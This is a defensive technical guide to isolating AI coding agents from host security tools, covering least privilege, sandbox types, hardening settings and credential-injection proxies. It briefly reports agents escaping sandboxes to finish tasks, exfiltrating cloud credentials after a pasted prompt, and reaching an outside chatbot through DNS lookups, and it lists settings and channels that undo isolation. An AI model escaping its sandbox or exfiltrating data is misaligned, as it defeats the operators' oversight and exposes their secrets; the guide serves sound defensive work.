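# Isolating AI agents from the host's security tools: sandbox boundaries, secrets and status channels

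## The parts of an agent runtime and what least privilege asks of them

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by using tools. It runs commands, edits files or calls web services, looks at the results and picks its next step. Companies use coding agents to fix bugs, review changes and run tests, often on machines that also hold passwords, other teams' code and network security software. To limit the damage an agent can do, administrators usually confine its commands to a sandbox, a restricted environment on the same machine.

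### The loop, the runtime and the host

A language model only produces text. The *agent runtime* is the software that turns this text into actions. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The runtime waits for an event, such as a user's message or a scheduled job. It then assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, stored memory, descriptions of the available tools and the request, and sends it to the model. If the reply contains a tool call, such as a command to run, the runtime executes it, adds the output to the list of messages and sends the list back to the model. This repeats until the model signals that it has finished or the runtime reaches its step limit.

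The user's request, file contents and command output all go into that one list. Pirch and colleagues tested four popular general-purpose runtimes, and all four mixed trusted and untrusted data this way.

The *host* is the machine and operating system on which the sandbox runs. The *sandbox* is the confined environment where the agent's commands run. It is often a *container*, which uses Linux kernel features to give the programs inside it their own view of files, processes and network while they share the host's kernel. It can also be a *microVM*, a small virtual machine with its own kernel. *Host security tooling* means the programs on the host that prevent, detect or record harmful activity: firewalls, secret stores, log collectors, and endpoint detection, which watches processes and files for signs of intrusion. Many of these programs run with high privileges because they have to see or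 control everything else on the machine.

Pirch and colleagues compare the model to an untrusted user of an operating system and the runtime to the kernel, which checks the user's requests. The comparison works only if the agent's commands cannot tamper with the runtime. If the runtime shares a sandbox with the commands, a hostile command may be able to alter it, so the host has to do the checking. It is safest to treat the model, its runtime and every process they start inside the sandbox as one party, the agent.

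### Least privilege, and why agents strain it

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles, including least privilege, which holds that every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires. This limits the damage from an accident or error and reduces the number of programs that someone has to audit after a misuse. Another principle, fail-safe defaults, denies access by default, so a designer has to justify each permission. A mistake then tends to cause a refusal, which somebody soon reports, whereas a mistake in a system that permits everything not explicitly forbidden tends to grant extra access, which may go unnoticed for years.

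A developer can work out in advance the smallest set of permissions an ordinary program needs. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) points out that a phone app's developer can declare the permissions the app needs, and an analyst can check them against the code. This works because the app does a fixed group of things. An agent has no such code to check, because it is given a task in ordinary language and the model chooses the steps as it goes.

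Their example is a request to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a service for hosting code. The agent should have permission only to open that issue and write in its comment box. Suppose the user then asks for a summary of the same issue. The agent should now lose its permission to write, but its context may already contain text from a stranger, in which case any software that uses that context to work out the new permissions is relying on tainted input. Wiping the context first would be safe, but the agent would lose whatever it had learned.

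What an agent reads can also change what it does, whereas a compiler skips comments in a source file. Anthropic's guide *Securely deploying AI agents* gives the example of a repository whose README contains unusual instructions, which the agent might work into its actions.

In practice, people grant agents far more access than their tasks need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant that connects to GitHub with a common type of access token. To summarise the open issues of one repository, the assistant needs two read-only tools. The token gives it about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository that its user can access. Agents also do not reliably choose the least privileged tool. The paper cites a test over 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose an over-privileged tool more than 30% of the time,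 although a less privileged one would have been enough.

Giving an agent few permissions and asking a person to approve each additional one offers limited protection. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users of the company's coding agent approved roughly 93% of permission prompts, and that the more prompts they saw, the less attention they paid to each.

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) is more optimistic. It argues that organisations settled for permissions by job role because nobody could reissue an employee's permissions for every task, whereas an agent's task arrives as text, so software can compute a fresh set of permissions each time. That seems right, but *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that it can be unclear which permissions a task needs, and that a manipulated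 prompt may request more than the user intended.

The same work distinguishes several levels at which least privilege applies, including which tools the agent sees, whether the current step needs a given tool, and which arguments the agent passes to it. These levels restrict a coding agent less than one would hope, because its main tool is a command shell, and permission to use a shell amounts to permission to run anything the shell can reach. Most of the restriction therefore has to come from the sandbox. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assigns part of this work to whoever deploys the agent, who should make sure it does not run with excessive access to the host.

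### Assuming that the agent is compromised

*Prompt injection* is text in material a model reads that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its operator. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, says he thinks the problem may never be completely fixed. A database engine can process commands and data differently, but a language model receives both as one run of text and predicts what comes next. Training can teach the model to favour the operator's words, but nothing inside it enforces the distinction.

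For *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 indirect prompt injection attempts against 13 models. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attackers could see the agent's conversation and knew which action to trigger, which is more than most real attackers know. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark with its own set of attacks, reported a higher average success rate, 19.6%, across the models it covered. Newer models resist injection better. The Decoder reported that on one test the success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Claude Opus 5, and that no attack worked on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios.

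Real attacks also seem to be rare, at least on GitHub. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched 142.7 million issues, pull requests (proposed code changes) and comments for hidden text and found 43 attacks on other people's agents. When they replayed the attacks against five models, one small, fast model carried out 19% of them. But more than half of the attacks targeted the agents that a project's maintainers use to sort issues, review changes or run builds. One in five named the target's real tools or output fields, so the attacker had studied the project first.

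A machine full of credentials still needs protection even though these numbers show few attacks and models that mostly ignore them, partly because an attacker who can file one issue can file a hundred. Anthropic puts the success rate against Claude Opus 4.7 at roughly 0.1% for a single attempt and at 5–6% after 100 attempts that adapt to the model's responses.

An agent can also go wrong without text injected by a stranger. In an internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a harmful prompt into the company's coding agent, and the agent sent out the employee's cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. The prompt came from the legitimate user, so a model that ignored all instructions from strangers would still have followed it. Anthropic has also seen its models escape a sandbox to finish a task, with no attacker involved.

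The *Security model* of NanoClaw, an open-source agent runtime, assumes that prompt injection eventually succeeds and that the agent then behaves as if the attacker had written its instructions. The designer's job is to work out what a fully compromised agent could do and to limit it. NanoClaw's creator, Gavriel Cohen, argues in *Don't trust AI agents* (2026) that the design should be the same whatever causes the agent to misbehave, and that enforcement belongs outside the agent.

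What a compromised agent could do is a better question than whether the model will fall for a trick, because an administrator can answer most of it by inspection. They can check which directories the sandbox contains, which network addresses it can reach, and which programs on the host accept input from it. A compromised agent can always do some harm. According to NanoClaw's documentation, it can still do everything that its task permits. It can destroy its own workspace, send messages to its usual recipients, make calls with the credentials it may use, and write notes into its memory that steer later sessions.

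### Three questions for every item on the host

The same inspection works for a single item on the host, whether it is a file, a connection or a running service:

1. Can the agent read it?
2. Can the agent change it?
3. Can the agent make the host act through it?

The first two questions correspond to two of the three kinds of violation that Saltzer and Schroeder distinguish: unauthorised release and unauthorised modification of information. The third kind, denial of use, doesn't need a separate question, because an agent that fills a shared disk until logging stops has changed something on the host, and one that gets a service to shut down has made the host act.

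"Change" has to include changes to the permissions themselves. Saltzer and Schroeder ask whether a user, O'Hara, has any way to access a certain file. The answer depends on O'Hara's current access, but also on whether O'Hara can alter the file's permissions, or the list of people who may alter them, and so on up the chain. In a sandbox, a writable configuration file can therefore matter more than a readable secret if the agent can use it to grant itself access at the next restart.

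Administrators are most likely to overlook the third question because a list of the agent's own permissions does not answer it. Parkinson and colleagues use the term *effective authority* for everything an agent can cause a system to do, directly or through a credential or tool server it can reach. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) describes an agent that has no access to sensitive data but can approve somebody else's access. Each of its permissions looks harmless in a review, but the data is still within its influence.

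Security engineers call a program that lends its power in this way a *confused deputy*. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a nearly true story from a company that sold computer time. The company's compiler kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the administrators gave it the right to write files there. The same directory held the billing records. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The compiler overwrote the billing records because it had permission to write there, even though the user did not.

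Hardy observes that the compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong only when the compiler received the extra right. The compiler then held authority from two sources, the company and the user, and had no way to specify which it was using for a given file. Hardy's remedy was for the user to hand over a *capability*, a token that both identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. The compiler would then have written the debugging output with the user's authority alone.

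An agent can play either the compiler or the unprivileged user in Hardy's story. David C calls language models inherently confusable deputies. For example, an outsider can write an issue that leads the agent to use its own permissions on the outsider's behalf. The agent then becomes the unprivileged user, and any host service that takes requests from the sandbox can become the compiler.

### A coding agent on a build server

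A hypothetical company runs a coding agent on its build server, a Linux machine that compiles and tests its software. The company's products include an open-source library, so anyone can report a bug in it. The agent reads a bug report, changes the code, runs the tests and proposes the fix for a human to review. The agent's runtime and all its commands run in one container, and the tests need no others. The agent needs four things for this work, and in each case it is tempting to grant more than the task requires.

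| What the task needs | Smallest useful grant | What the task does not need |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source code | Read and write one working copy of the library | Other projects, home directories, the server's configuration |
| A package source | Download libraries from the company's mirror | Publishing packages, the rest of the internet |
| The code host | Read the library's issues, fetch its code, push a new branch, open a pull request | Merging, changing settings, other repositories |
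| A model API | Send prompts and receive replies | Other functions of the same account, such as file storage or billing |

Two of these grants involve a secret, because the code host and the model API each require a credential. The agent doesn't need to hold these credentials if a proxy outside the container adds them to its requests.

The server also runs five services for the company's own purposes:

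- **The container daemon** starts and stops containers, including the agent's. It runs as root, the all-powerful administrator account, and can place any host directory inside a new container.
- **The endpoint detection program** watches the machine for malware and intrusions. Vendors call such a program an "agent" too, though it need not involve a language model.
- **The firewall** decides which network connections leave the machine.
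- **The secret store** holds passwords and access tokens for the agent's task and for many unrelated jobs.
- **The log shipper** collects log files, including the agent's, and forwards them to a central system where staff search them.

The agent doesn't need access to the five to fix a bug in the library. Each has more authority than the agent, so each could act as its deputy if it accepts requests from the container. The agent may still work better if it knows a few facts about them. When a firewall rule blocks a download, for example, it helps the agent to know the cause and that retrying won't work. The host can tell the agent this without connecting it to the firewall.

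## Choosing the isolation boundary and checking what it hides

A program must ask the kernel to open a file, start another program or send data over the network. The kernel checks each request, called a *system call*, and carries it out. Every sandbox restricts these calls, limits what they can reach, or sends them to a different kernel. To compare two sandboxes, it helps to know which kernel receives the agent's system calls and how much of the host that kernel exposes.

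Checking commands in the agent runtime cannot replace operating-system restrictions. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* explains that the runtime cannot monitor or control the programs that a command starts, whereas operating-system restrictions cover every process in the sandbox.

### Operating-system sandboxing of a process

The lightest boundary restricts an ordinary process on the host. macOS does this with Seatbelt, which applies a profile of permitted operations. Linux offers several features that tools can combine. *Namespaces* give a process its own view of part of the system, such as the file tree or the network. The tool bubblewrap starts a program inside new namespaces. *Landlock* lets a process give up access to all files and network ports except those on a list. *seccomp* filters system calls by type.

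Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Sandlock*, describe a tool that uses Landlock and seccomp without needing administrator rights. It works in this order:

1. A supervisor process creates a child process, which waits.
2. The child receives its Landlock rules and then a seccomp filter, which refuses dangerous calls that Landlock does not cover.
3. The child starts the agent's command. Neither the command nor any program it launches can remove the restrictions.
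4. Some decisions depend on details known only at run time, such as the address of a connection. The kernel pauses these calls and notifies the supervisor, which checks its own copy of the address and makes the connection itself. The command therefore can't swap the address after the check.

All permitted calls still go to the host's kernel, and Wang and Zheng exclude flaws in that kernel from their threat model. Landlock and seccomp also restrict access without giving the agent a separate view of the machine. The agent may be able to see that an endpoint detection program is running unless the policy blocks the directory that lists processes or bubblewrap supplies a separate process namespace.

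### Containers

A container runtime such as Docker creates a full set of namespaces, makes a prepared file tree the container's root directory, sets limits on memory and processor time, and starts the program. The program can access only the host files that somebody has mounted. By default it cannot list the firewall, the log shipper or any other host process, though it can read the host's kernel version and some hardware details.

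When an agent runs in a Docker container, its system calls go straight to the host's kernel. Linux has more than 300 system calls, and Docker's default seccomp filter blocks about 44 of them, according to Anthropic. A flaw in any of the remaining calls could let the agent escape.

### gVisor

gVisor places a second kernel between the agent and the host. This kernel, the Sentry, is an ordinary program that reimplements Linux in Go, a language that prevents most memory errors. gVisor's introduction for security researchers follows a simple call through it. A process in the sandbox asks for its own process number. gVisor intercepts the call, and the Sentry looks up the number in its own table and returns it without contacting the host's kernel.

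Other requests need help from the host. For example, if one process waits for data from another, the Sentry may call the host's kernel to pause a thread. The Sentry makes such calls itself and never passes on the agent's. *The True Cost of Containing* (Young, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) counted 211 Linux calls that the Sentry offered to programs and 55 host calls that it used to implement them. To escape, an attacker would have to exploit both the Sentry and the host's kernel, which share no code.

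The slowdown depends heavily on the workload. Anthropic reports almost none for pure computation, about 2× for simple system calls, and 10–200× for work that constantly opens and closes files. Young and colleagues measured similar slowdowns of 2.2× for simple calls and 216× for opening and closing a file stored outside the sandbox. Importing Python modules from outside the sandbox, a more realistic task, usually took two to four times as long.

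These file measurements are from 2019 and probably overstate today's slowdown. The Sentry then had to go through a helper process to open each host file. gVisor's *Faster filesystem access with Directfs* (2023) describes a change that lets the Sentry open files directly, which made a basic file query more than twice as fast. In exchange, gVisor now relies less on its system call filter and more on Linux's own file isolation. Another change keeps modifications to the container's root directory inside the sandbox. Both changes are on by default, according to gVisor's documentation. gVisor's *Releasing Systrap* (2023) also introduced a faster way of intercepting system calls.

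*Caging the Agents* (2026) reports an overhead of 2–5 milliseconds for each new network connection and 20–40% for reading files in sequence. These delays mattered little in the healthcare deployment it describes, because each model reply took 500–3,000 milliseconds. They may matter more for a coding agent, since build jobs read many source files and write many outputs, as gVisor's *Rootfs Overlay* (2023) notes. An administrator should therefore time the project's own test suite before deciding.

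Programs can also behave differently on a reimplemented kernel. Engineers at Tencent compared gVisor with ordinary containers on 74,379 coding tasks and reported the results on gVisor's blog in April 2026. At first the pass rate was 85.18% under gVisor and 86.78% in ordinary containers. After repairs, gVisor's rate rose to 86.91%. Many failures came from a few repositories, so one repair could fix hundreds of tasks. Compatibility therefore seems a weak reason to avoid gVisor for coding, although a particular project can still need a feature that gVisor lacks.

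### MicroVMs

In a microVM, the agent's system calls go to the guest kernel, which the processor's virtualization hardware isolates from the host. Control passes to the hypervisor, the host software that runs the virtual machine, only at certain events, such as a request to an emulated disk. To reach the host, an attacker who takes over the guest kernel still has to find a flaw in the hypervisor or its emulated devices. A microVM leaves out most devices, which keeps this code small. According to Anthropic, Firecracker, a widely used microVM, can start in under 125 milliseconds and adds less than 5 MiB to the memory used by the guest kernel and the agent's programs.

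*Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) shows how little such a machine needs. It runs each job in a Firecracker microVM without a network card. The microVM's only link to the host is *vsock*, a direct connection between a virtual machine and its host. This link carries three channels: commands from the host, requests to an outside proxy, and start-up settings. The agent can't look up internet names because the microVM has no network interface.

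Sandbox products often add connections to the host for convenience. Docker's *Isolation layers* describes a sandbox that runs each agent in a microVM, but its run command gives the agent write access to the user's current directory on the host by default. Programs inside the sandbox can also put text on the host's clipboard and request signatures made with the user's SSH keys, and some tool servers run on the host, outside the virtual machine. An administrator who reads only "microVM" in the product description would miss these connections.

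Stronger boundaries also hide the agent from the host's security tools. The host's process list doesn't show individual processes inside gVisor or a microVM, so an endpoint detection program gets less detail than it would from a container. gVisor offers its own runtime monitoring as a partial replacement. For a microVM, the company would have to install monitoring inside the guest, where a compromised agent might tamper with it.

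| Boundary | Kernel that serves the agent's calls | What the agent sees of the host | What endpoint detection on the host sees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Process sandbox | The host's | Whatever the rules leave visible, possibly including other processes | Each of the agent's processes |
| Container | The host's | Mounted files, kernel version, some hardware details | Each of the agent's processes |
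| gVisor | The Sentry, with limited help from the host's | Mounted files and some hardware details | gVisor's own processes |
| MicroVM | A separate guest kernel | Shared directories and devices | The virtual machine as a whole |

Start-up time rarely decides the choice of boundary. Wang and Zheng give approximate times of 6 milliseconds for their own tool, 30 for bubblewrap, 100 for Firecracker, 200 for gVisor and 300 for Docker. Loading software can take much longer than any of these. In *Readie*, Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026) timed a container that had to fetch its image over the network. It took 17.4 seconds to become ready, including 15 seconds to download and unpack a single layer of packages. A sandbox restored from a saved copy, with one package already in memory, was ready in 0.29–0.42 seconds. A company that finds its sandboxes slow should look at its images before weakening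 the boundary.

### Hardening a container, and the settings that undo it

A container can isolate an agent tightly or barely at all. Anthropic's guide includes a hardened Docker configuration, and most of its settings also apply under gVisor.

| Setting | What it does |
| --- | --- |
| Drop all capabilities | Linux divides the administrator's powers into separate *capabilities*, such as changing network settings or mounting disks. This removes all of them. |
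| No new privileges | Stops a process from gaining rights by running a program that normally executes with its owner's rights, as some system tools do. |
| seccomp profile | Blocks system calls that the task does not need. A custom profile can block more than Docker's default. |
| Read-only root | Stops the agent from altering installed programs. Temporary directories in memory take its scratch files and disappear when the container stops. |
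| No network | Leaves no interface to other machines, so direct connections and name lookups fail. |
| Process, memory and processor limits | Stop a runaway or hostile program from exhausting the host. The example allows 100 processes, 2 GB of memory and 2 processors. |
| Unprivileged user | Runs the agent under an ordinary user number instead of as root. |

Some of these values need adjusting for a coding agent. The example mounts the source code read-only, which suits a reviewer, but an agent that fixes bugs needs a writable copy. It also forbids running programs from the temporary directories, which breaks any build that compiles and runs tests there. A parallel test suite may need more than 100 processes. With the network off, the agent can reach the model API, the code host and the package mirror only if the administrator mounts a socket that leads to a proxy outside the container.

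Docker can also map the container's root user to an unprivileged user on the host, which limits the damage if the agent escapes. Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, also pins the image by its cryptographic digest so that nobody can substitute a different image under the same name.

A single additional setting can cancel most of this protection:

- **Privileged mode** restores all capabilities, removes the seccomp filter and exposes the host's devices. A process that can write directly to the host's disk doesn't need permission for any particular file.
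- **The host's process namespace** shows the agent every process on the machine, including the endpoint detection program. If the agent also has enough rights, it can stop those processes or read their memory.
- **The host's network namespace** gives the agent the host's interfaces. It can then contact services that accept only local connections and therefore often ask for no password.
- **A writable host mount** lets the agent change the host's files directly. Even a narrow mount is dangerous if it holds scripts or configuration that the host later runs.

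Mounting the container daemon's socket belongs with these, because the daemon can create a privileged container on request. People usually add such settings to fix a failing job, such as a build that has to create container images, and the job keeps working after everyone has forgotten why they were added. Podala Narasimha calls privileged containers, host namespaces and host mounts the most direct paths from a compromised container to the machine. Kubernetes, a system for managing containers across many machines, can reject all of them under its "restricted" standard. A company that uses plain Docker has to enforce the same rule in the script that starts the agent.

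*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026) found that capable agents can escape misconfigured containers, and InfoQ's *Repeated VM Escapes By GPT-5.6-Cyber Based Agents* (2026) reported that they can also escape unpatched virtual machines. Whichever boundary a company chooses, it has to review the configuration and promptly update the host's kernel, gVisor or the hypervisor.

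### How firmly a limit holds

A company that wants all of an agent's traffic to pass through a proxy could put the proxy's address in an environment variable, a named value that programs read when they start. Many tools use this variable, but nothing forces them to. Anthropic notes that the built-in web request function of Node.js, a common JavaScript runtime, ignores it by default. Alternatively, a mechanism outside the sandbox could redirect every connection to the proxy, regardless of a program's settings. The company could also remove the network interface and leave only a socket to the proxy.

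georgebuilds' *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy* scores such differences from 0 to 4. It applies the scale separately to seven layers: isolation from the host, resource limits, files, network, credentials, control over actions, and logging. For the network, the scores work out like this:

| Score | Level | Network example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | None | The agent can connect anywhere |
| 1 | Cooperative: the confined process can ignore the limit | A proxy environment variable |
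| 2 | Software-enforced: a separate program applies it, and an operator can reconfigure that program | A proxy that receives all traffic through a forced redirect |
| 3 | Kernel-enforced: nobody can weaken it during the session | A kernel-level filter on addresses and ports |
| 4 | Structural: the resource is absent from the sandbox | No network interface |

A mechanism with any escape hatch scores at most 1, however sophisticated the rest of it is. The full text of *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)* adds that a limit enforced inside the sandbox cannot be stronger than the boundary around it. An ordinary container without a network interface therefore doesn't really earn a 4, because the host's kernel isolates the container's network and a flaw in that kernel could undo the isolation.

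Whoever writes a network filter has to foresee every route out of the sandbox. Ghosh cites a September 2026 OpenAI report about a research agent in a training sandbox that reached an outside chatbot through name lookups, which the network filter did not cover. A sandbox with no network interface has no such routes to filter, except those its proxy permits.

The taxonomy's scores are too coarse for choosing a product. A well-configured process sandbox and gVisor both score 3 for isolation from the host, although gVisor exposes far less of the host's kernel. A high score on one layer is also little guide to the others. The cloud sandbox E2B scores 4 for isolation but 1 for credentials, because the agent can read them as environment variables. In TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, the chief executive of Coder, which sells development environments, dates the taxonomy to March 2026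 and notes that nearly all its product scores come from documentation instead of hands-on tests. The taxonomy is most useful as a set of questions to ask about one's own sandbox, and the answers need checking on the running system.

### A boundary for the build server

The invented company's agent reads bug reports from strangers and runs code on a machine that also has a secret store and a container daemon. An ordinary container, even a hardened one, is too weak because a flaw in the shared kernel could expose all of this. NVIDIA recommends full virtualization for such agents and regards gVisor as an intermediate step.

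If the build server is instead a virtual machine rented from a cloud provider, without access to the processor's virtualization hardware, a microVM would require a different server. gVisor runs inside ordinary virtual machines and works with Docker, so the company would keep its container, apply the hardened settings and run it under gVisor. It would give the agent a fresh copy of the library and accept somewhat slower builds. gVisor blocks connections to the host's sockets by default, so the administrator would have to enable them for the proxy and then strictly limit which sockets the container contains. If the company later moves to hardware that supports microVMs, it should switch to one, since the agent's needs would stay the same.

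Before the agent starts, an administrator writes down what should be in the container. A short script then runs inside the container, lists what is actually there, and compares the two lists.

| What the script lists | What should be there | What would be a warning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Processes | The agent runtime and the programs it started | The container daemon, endpoint detection or any other host service |
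| Mounts | A read-only root, temporary directories, one working copy, the proxy's socket | A home directory, another project, system configuration or host logs |
| Sockets | The one that leads to the proxy | The container daemon's or the secret store's |
| Devices | A terminal and standard software devices, such as the random number source | A disk or any other host hardware |
| Network interfaces | Only loopback, which connects the container to itself | An interface to the host or the company network |

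The script should search the file tree for sockets as well as list open connections, because a mounted socket appears as a file and may not have an open connection yet. It should also record the user ID and the remaining capabilities.

A listing only shows what exists, so the script should also attempt a few things that ought to fail, such as writing to the root directory and connecting directly to an outside address. A mistake in Docker's settings could start the container without gVisor, and everything else might look normal. The script can check for this by requesting the kernel log, because gVisor's Sentry returns a made-up log containing jokes, such as a line about searching for needles in stacks.

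The company should run the script in a fresh container with the same settings the agent will get, before the agent has run any command, because a compromised agent could falsify a later result. Ghosh's system likewise does not rely on what software in the virtual machine reports about itself. If the lists differ, the start-up script should not launch the agent. Ghosh automates a similar test, with 13 checks that include the absence of a network interface. It takes 28.5 seconds, including the image download and start-up, which is short enough to repeat after every change to the image, the settings or the host.

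The inventory can still miss access that looks like an expected item. Docker warns that a file in a mounted directory may be a *hard link*, a second name for a file stored elsewhere on the same disk. If an agent edits the link, the file outside the directory changes too, although the list of mounts looks correct. Copying the source files into a new directory, without preserving links, avoids this. The inventory also does not cover the contents of expected files, so a working copy containing a password would pass.

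## Keeping credentials outside the sandbox and out of the logs

The coding agent on the build server uses two services that require a credential, the code host and the model API. If the company put both credentials into environment variables inside the container, every program there could read them, including a test that a stranger persuaded the agent to run by filing a bug report. *Credential injection* avoids this. A proxy outside the sandbox holds the credentials and adds the right one to each outgoing request, so the agent never has them.

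### One request through the proxy

Suppose the agent wants to read an issue on the code host. Docker's *Manage credentials* and Lens' *Credential Bindings* describe two products that handle such a request in much the same way:

1. A program in the sandbox sends the request with a placeholder, such as "proxy-managed", where the access token belongs. It could also send no token, but some programs refuse to start without one.
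2. The proxy looks for the destination on the *egress allowlist*, the list of network destinations that the sandbox may contact. If the destination is missing, the proxy refuses the request.
3. The proxy checks whether one of its stored credentials belongs to that destination.
4. It decrypts the request and overwrites the authentication header, the line that identifies the sender, with the real token.
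5. It encrypts the request again, sends it to the code host and passes the reply back to the program.

Docker's proxy adds credentials only to encrypted requests. Anyone on the network path could read a token in an unencrypted one.

A proxy can also leak a secret by inserting it in the wrong part of a request. Docker lets users define custom secrets, each with its own placeholder. According to an earlier version of Docker's *Manage credentials*, the proxy replaced the placeholder wherever it appeared in a request. A compromised agent could have published the real secret by posting the placeholder as a comment on a service that accepts comments. The proxy now replaces each placeholder only in the headers configured for its secret.

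### Getting past the encryption

HTTPS encrypts traffic between a program and a server so that nobody in between can read or change it. An ordinary proxy receives the name of the host and passes the encrypted data along, but it can't read the authentication header or fill it in. Anthropic describes three ways to solve this problem.

The easiest way to have a proxy add the key works only for the model API. The administrator can set the API address in Anthropic's agent runtime to the proxy's address. The runtime then sends its requests to the proxy unencrypted, over a connection that never leaves the machine, and the proxy adds the key and encrypts the requests before sending them to the API.

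For other services, the proxy can end the encrypted connection itself and start a new one to the real server. To do so, it must present a certificate in the server's name. Programs normally reject such a certificate, so the administrator configures the sandbox to trust the proxy's certificate authority, which signs these certificates. This works for any web service, but some programs keep their own list of trusted authorities and need separate configuration. The proxy can also read everything in the connections it decrypts. Varlock's *Docker Sandboxes* notes that Docker's proxy decrypts connections to the hosts for which it injects credentials.

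The third option is a custom tool. The agent calls the tool to open a pull request, and a service outside the sandbox makes the authenticated request. Nobody has to intercept encrypted traffic, because the service is an ordinary client of the code host. *Agyn* (Benkovich and Valkov, 2026) describes a platform that runs each tool server in its own container, next to the agent's. Each secret goes only to the container that needs it, and the agent's container has its own file tree and processes.

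A custom tool takes more work because someone has to write one for each service, but it can restrict the agent more. On the build server, a tool could offer only the four actions the agent needs on the code host and leave out merging. The company could therefore use a custom tool for the code host and the address setting for the model API. If the package mirror needs no credential, the company can then avoid decrypting any traffic.

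### Closing the routes around the proxy

Credential injection doesn't stop a program from bypassing the proxy and connecting to the internet directly. Such a connection would lack the token, but it could still send the company's source code to an outside server, and the proxy would not log it.

NanoClaw uses an environment variable to direct its agents' traffic to a proxy, but programs can ignore the variable. Its "egress lockdown" puts the agent's container on an internal network where only the proxy is reachable. The lockdown is off by default because it breaks tools that can't use a proxy. If an administrator turns it on and NanoClaw can't set it up, no agent starts.

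Docker instead redirects all outgoing TCP connections, including web traffic, through a proxy on the host, whether or not the program cooperates. Programs that use the proxy settings can have credentials added to their requests. Other connections go through a second, transparent proxy that applies the allowlist but adds no credentials, so a program can't avoid the allowlist by ignoring the settings.

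Data can still leak through other kinds of traffic. A flaw in Docker Sandboxes, listed as CVE-2026-12039 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, involved name lookups, the requests that turn a name such as example.com into a network address. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026), the allowlist covered web requests, but the sandbox's name server forwarded lookups for any name. A lookup eventually reaches whoever runs the domain, so the name itself can carry data out. MITRE's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026) lists versions from 0.13.0 up to, but not including, 0.33.0 as affected.

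A proxy that doesn't decrypt traffic also has to rely on the host name the program gives it. Anthropic warns that a program may be able to name an allowed host and reach a different one behind the same provider. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reports that in October 2026 researchers found that a flaw in Vercel Sandbox's network filtering could let data leave through an approved server.

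Even a perfect filter lets the agent send data to every destination on the allowlist, and GitLab adds that if an agent takes over an allowed service, it gains that service's connections too. The list should therefore be short. For the build server, it needs two entries, the model API and the package mirror, plus the code host's tool. The build server's container has no network interface, only a socket to the proxy. The proxy looks up the names itself, so the container needs no name server.

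### What three products leave in the sandbox

| Product | What the agent can read | Where the valuable secret stays | What happens when something is missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Docker Sandboxes | A placeholder | The host's credential store | In an unattended run, an unapproved credential stays on the host and the sandbox starts without it |
| NanoClaw | A placeholder | A vault on the host | If the vault is unreachable, the agent does not start |
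| OpenAI's sandbox setup | A restricted key | Outside the environment, in a place the customer chooses | The customer has to decide |

NanoClaw keeps secrets in a vault, a program that injects them into requests. If the vault is down, NanoClaw *fails closed*, meaning it doesn't start the agent, rather than keeping it working by passing it the raw keys. GitLab's agent platform fails open by default. If it can't create its sandbox, it prints a warning in the job log and runs the agent without a sandbox, so the job may look successful. GitLab 19.6 added a setting that makes such jobs fail.

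Docker normally keeps secrets in the credential store that comes with the user's desktop, such as the macOS Keychain. Many Linux servers have no desktop, so Docker saves the secrets there in a file protected only by file permissions. The build server's administrator has to keep that file out of every sandbox. Docker can also run a helper program on the host to fetch a secret when the proxy needs it. If the agent can write to the helper's directory, it can replace the helper, and the host will run the replacement.

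OpenAI's *Sandbox security* describes a key that connects a customer's environment to OpenAI's service. Code written by the agent can read this key, but the key can only connect environments. The customer's main application key stays outside the sandbox. For credentials to other companies' services, OpenAI recommends an external proxy, which the customer has to set up.

A restricted key protects less than a placeholder, but it is simpler and doesn't depend on a proxy working correctly. It is suitable when the key can do almost nothing. The company's code host token can change code, so the tool should hold it outside the sandbox.

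### Using a secret without extracting it

If an agent extracts a key, an attacker can use it from any computer until somebody revokes it. If the agent can only use the key through a proxy, the misuse ends when the sandbox stops, and the company can filter and record every request at the proxy. While the sandbox runs, though, a compromised agent can still do everything the key permits, such as pushing a hundred branches or spending the month's model budget.

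SSH agent forwarding is an example of the difference. SSH is a protocol for logging in to other machines, and developers also use it to fetch and push code. An *SSH agent* is a program, unrelated to AI, that holds a user's private keys. When a server requires proof of identity, the SSH agent signs the server's challenge and returns only the signature. Forwarding makes the SSH agent's socket available inside the sandbox.

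Docker Sandboxes forwards the SSH agent by default. The private key stays on the host, where processes in the sandbox can't copy it, but any of them can request a signature. A hostile test script could therefore log in to any server that accepts the user's key and that the network rules allow it to reach. It could also sign a code change, which would appear to come from the user. Network rules don't prevent that signing, because the signature comes back through the socket without an outside connection. The build server's AI agent doesn't need SSH, so the company should turn forwarding off.

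Three measures limit what an agent, or a thief, can do with a credential: narrow permissions, a short lifetime and approval of individual requests.

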